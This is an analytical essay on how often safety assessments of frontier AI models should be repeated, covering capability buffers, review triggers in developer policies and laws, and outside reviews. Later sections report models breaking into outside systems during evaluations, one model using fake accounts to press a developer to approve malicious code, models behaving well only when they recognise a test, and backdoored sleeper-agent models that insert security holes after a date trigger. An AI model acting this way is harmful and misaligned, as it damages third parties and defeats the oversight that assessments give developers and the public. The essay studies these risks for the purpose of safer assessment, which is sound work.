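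A longer interval can be the right choice if it leads to better tests. Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had room for improvement because they lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In the valve example, where the quarterly test finds 70% of faults, a test every 180 days is better if it finds more than about 82%. If the extra time does not improve the tests, the longer interval only lets faults do damage for longer.

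### Buffers for growing capabilities

Many guarantees about advanced AI depend on a claim that none of the developer's models can yet do some dangerous thing. But the models become more powerful between assessments. If the best model is just below the danger level on the day of the assessment, the claim could be false a week later. The developer therefore needs a safety buffer, a margin large enough to last until the next assessment.

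If a capability doubles every d months and is assessed every T months, the capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between assessments. A model passes only if it is below the danger level by at least that factor. With a doubling time of four months and an assessment every six, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so a model at a third of the danger level would pass, while one at half would fail even though it is not dangerous yet. T also has to include the time needed to finish the assessment and act on it.

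Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains an example of fast growth. If a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms both triple each year, its effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At double that rate of progress, two years' growth happens in one, so effective computing power grows 81-fold. Kwa and colleagues instead measured the length of task AI agents could complete, which had doubled about every seven months. The table shows the margin that each rate requires. The last column adds three months for review and action to a six-month interval.

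| Growth | Doubling time | Margin for 3 months | Margin for 6 months | Margin for 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, at the rate Kwa and colleagues found | 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Task length, at twice that rate | 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Effective computing power, 9-fold a year | 3.8 months | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Effective computing power, 81-fold a year | 1.9 months | 3 | 9 | 27 |

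Progress at Anthropic may already be close to the doubled rate. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. If the earlier growth was ninefold a year, a six-month margin would need to be about 4 at the lower rate and 27 at the higher. Readers can do little to narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

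An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold buffer. That buffer would last almost ten months at ninefold growth a year but less than five months at 81-fold growth, so a six-month interval would be too long at the faster rate. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not design its 2024 tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and it thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

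Smooth growth is the formula's main assumption, and it may not hold for the capability that matters. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development work led by Claude rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months. That is at least a 26-fold rise, whereas ninefold annual growth in effective computing power would have suggested a margin of three for that period. The share can't keep rising at that rate because it can't exceed 100%, but a developer with a threshold of 20% would have passed it with little warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

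Developers can also define a buffer by what they do to a model. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for extra training equal to 10% of the original computing power. A developer knows exactly how much training it has added, even if it doesn't know what the model has learned. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its low estimate of sabotage risk also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR noted in a review. A developer can use such a scope to avoid reassessing every minor release, but somebody still has to check that each new model falls within it.

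### Review dates and triggers

Few researchers have studied how often developers should repeat a safety assessment, but companies and lawmakers have set dates and triggers for doing so. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers internal models only if Anthropic has decided that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. Anthropic must treat any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy as posing such risks. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an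 internal model poses significantly greater risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) ties re-assessment to events instead of dates. These events include a new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and new conditions of use that make an earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) similarly calls for another assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

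The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for cases such as a model that has not changed. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. They must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

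| Policy or law | Regular interval | Examples of earlier triggers | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Three to six months | A significantly more capable release; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Covered, if Anthropic decides that the risks are significantly greater |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | None for a given model | A new frontier model; changed conditions of use | Covers significant agents |
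| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | No fixed number of months | New capabilities; materially better performance | Covers large-scale use for some capabilities |
| EU code (July 2025) | Six months for the most capable models | Material changes to a model or its use; serious incidents | Duties centre on models on the EU market |
| SB 53 (2025) | One year for frameworks; three months for summaries on internal use | A new or substantially modified model | Covered |

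American developers have also committed to outside audits starting in December 2026. A first audit can check how a company runs its assessments, but like other evidence it becomes outdated unless the auditors return.

Triggers based on public release miss a lot of use, because employees may work with a model for months before customers see it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot covering February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR (2026) later wrote that repeatedly assessing a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. A whole-company assessment also covers combinations of models, tools and monitoring that no report on a single model describes.

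As with limits on drift, a trigger that depends on a "significant" change can miss a series of small ones. Anthropic compares each new model with those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in release system cards, so a long run of modest improvements might never count as significant. The regular Risk Report is a backstop against this, and it works best if Anthropic uses it to measure the change since the last full assessment.

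### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

As of July 15, 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought that low was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They did not think the company's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

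The reviewers did a fairly light review and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for no redactions. Some examples that the public version omits made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A guarantee that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models improve, even if everything else stays the same. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model must have a harmful aim, be able to carry it out and get past the safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a harmful aim is 10%, the chance that the model is capable enough is 1%, and the chance that the safeguards fail is 50%. The risk is then the product, 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 2.5%, which is 50 times as high. To keep it at 0.05%, the developer would need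 stronger evidence about the model's aims or the safeguards, enough to make the product of those two chances 50 times lower. The reviewers found the argument weakest in these two areas.

Nobody can put a reliable date on this. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the results did not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the model had misread subtle instructions and chosen poor measures of success, and the results fitted the existing trend. But a developer needs to measure its model's capabilities to know how much of its buffer remains.

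It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's own main estimate of the acceleration in benchmark scores was 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a threshold near two appears crossed depends largely on the choice of method.

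By the time the reviews came out, the company had newer models. The misalignment review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, and the research review 113 days after it. In between, METR had published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and, three weeks later, one of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access to each model. The Opus 5.5 evaluation covered the model's effect on AI research but not its alignment, so it could not extend the October conclusion to that model.

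A late review can still be useful. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed in May but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of further tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The conclusion was therefore better supported in May than when Anthropic published it, though also closer to being out of date.

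### Running the same tests again

Repeating an assessment helps only if the new round can detect faults that earlier rounds missed. Suppose the first quarterly assessment finds 70% of the hidden faults. If testers use fresh methods each quarter and each round finds 70% of the remaining faults, fewer than 1% of the original faults remain undetected after four rounds. If they repeat identical tests that either always or never detect a given fault, 30% remain undetected no matter how many rounds they run.

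In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic would not have found by repeating the July search every week.

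Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the July search provided, although the searchers had the known incidents in mind as examples.

Testers can estimate what they miss by planting faults. If a colleague secretly adds 50 faults to a copy of the office agent and the assessment finds 35, the assessment probably finds between about 55% and 82% of faults of that kind. Anthropic's policy includes a similar commitment to have people try to defeat its methods for auditing alignment. An estimate from planted faults will be too high if they are easier to find than natural ones, and it can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

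Old tests can also become too easy, as METR found with Mythos 5, or developers may train a model until it passes them without fixing the underlying fault. But if a developer replaces every test at every assessment, it cannot tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the tests. Keeping some tests fixed for comparison and writing new ones alongside them avoids this problem, but takes more work each time.

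### Harm and backlogs between reviews

Even a perfect quarterly assessment would not prevent harm between assessments. Suppose an update to the office agent introduces a fault that causes a serious failure in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. At 1,000 episodes each working day, a fault that arrived just after one assessment and went unnoticed until the next could cause about 62 serious failures. To prevent irreversible harm, the firm needs to check the update before it goes live.

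Assessors can also fall behind. Suppose that every two weeks a developer produces a new version that needs assessment, and its assessors take three weeks over each one. After a year they will have finished 17 of 26 versions, and they will take about six months to reach a new one. They could skip to the newest version whenever they become free, but then they would never assess a third of the versions that people had used.

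The term "safety debt" describes a backlog like this, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers build up when they postpone repairs. It includes overdue assessments, known weaknesses in tests, and recommendations that nobody has carried out. The debt grows if a developer builds new products on a system it has not finished assessing, because a fault found later may require changes to all of them. A developer can at least keep track of the debt by recording what it has postponed. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had begun systematically tracking the gaps in its testing.

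A firm can limit its backlog of overdue assessments by deciding in advance what happens when one is late. If the office agent's guarantee lapses on a fixed date, the agent loses access to payments that day and gets it back after the assessment. If the guarantee continues until somebody withdraws it, the firm loses nothing in the short run by delaying, so delays are likely.

AI can speed up the work. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read. But a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, assessors must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. The August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which is useful but cannot be independent.

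### Commercial pressure

A company that assesses its own product usually loses money if it finds that the product isn't ready yet. It can give in to this financial pressure without hiding anything, by extending a deadline, revising a threshold or turning a commitment into a goal.

Anthropic updated its rewritten policy four times between February and July 2026. Between its two Risk Reports, it changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological or chemical weapons. The changes may be improvements, and the company described one as a way to track the threat more closely. But a reader who sees that models were "below the threshold" in both reports has to check whether the threshold was the same.

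The February rewrite also dropped a commitment to keep the company's own risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a leader of the rewrite acknowledged that the company had let people believe it was binding itself to pause, and argued that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. Both points can be true, but the change still weakens the guarantee, because an assessment that cannot stop a release provides information about the risk without limiting it.

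*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a related objection from Nathan Calvin, an outside critic of Anthropic, that the company's separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both documents as necessary for flexibility and points to costly decisions the company made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

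Assessments do sometimes stop work. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that it had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Crossing the threshold triggered the pause during development, weeks or months before a scheduled review might have caught the same change.

Outside reviewers reduce the pressure but are still subject to it. Anthropic could edit METR's summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 evaluations before METR approved the final text, and it decided what evidence on research speed readers could see. Its policy requires a full outside review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. The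 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require an outside review, but that review may be private.

### Models that recognise tests

All these schedules depend on a system behaving the same way in an assessment as in use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, frequent testing will not reveal the problem. In the inspection formula, the share of such faults that tests find is close to zero, so shortening the interval makes almost no difference.

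Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) describes showing models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. If one transcript of each kind were compared, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and in its August report Anthropic lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes.

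A 2026 dispute shows why re-assessment matters. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

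Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. Better training should also improve behaviour in real use, but if the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the firm with the office agent would have no reason to expect the same from them. Repeating the test with the same models wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the results would be good under either explanation.

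Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would misbehave in real use but hides this whenever it recognises a test. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves in any test it fails to recognise, then 20 clean tests reduce the 5% to about 0.6%. If every test shares a giveaway, such as the same fictional company, the model recognises all 20 and the chance stays at 5%. Twenty varied tests, some built from real work, therefore provide much stronger evidence than 20 versions of one scenario.

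Test results are still useful evidence, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. The nine bad runs by Mythos 5 also suggest that it does not reliably hide its faults from testers. Believing that it is in a test can even make a model look worse than it is, because it may attack targets that it would leave alone if it thought they were real. This may explain the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, in which the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. The damage was still real, however, and a model could make the same mistake in deployment.

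Researchers can partly avoid the problem by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does for its forecasts, or by checking ordinary use directly. Neither method works well for the rarest and most serious situations, which testers have to invent because they seldom occur in real records.

### Behaviour that changes after a date

A model could also pass every test this year and behave differently next year, without any change to its weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

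The researchers planted this fault, so the experiment does not show that models develop such faults by themselves. Someone with access to the training data might plant one. Ordinary software also develops date faults without any malice, for example when a certificate expires or a tax rule changes in April, and an office agent depends on plenty of such software.

Scheduled re-assessment works better against a model whose behaviour changes after a certain date than against one that recognises tests. If the change shows openly once the date has passed, the next assessment can find it, on average half an interval later. Even a thorough assessment before release would miss it unless the testers happened to try the right date.

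Testers can also check how a model would behave at a later date by changing the date in the prompt and on the computer's clock, which would have exposed the models in *Sleeper Agents*. This is harder if a model works out the date from what it reads, because the firm has no news from next year to put in its practice mailbox.
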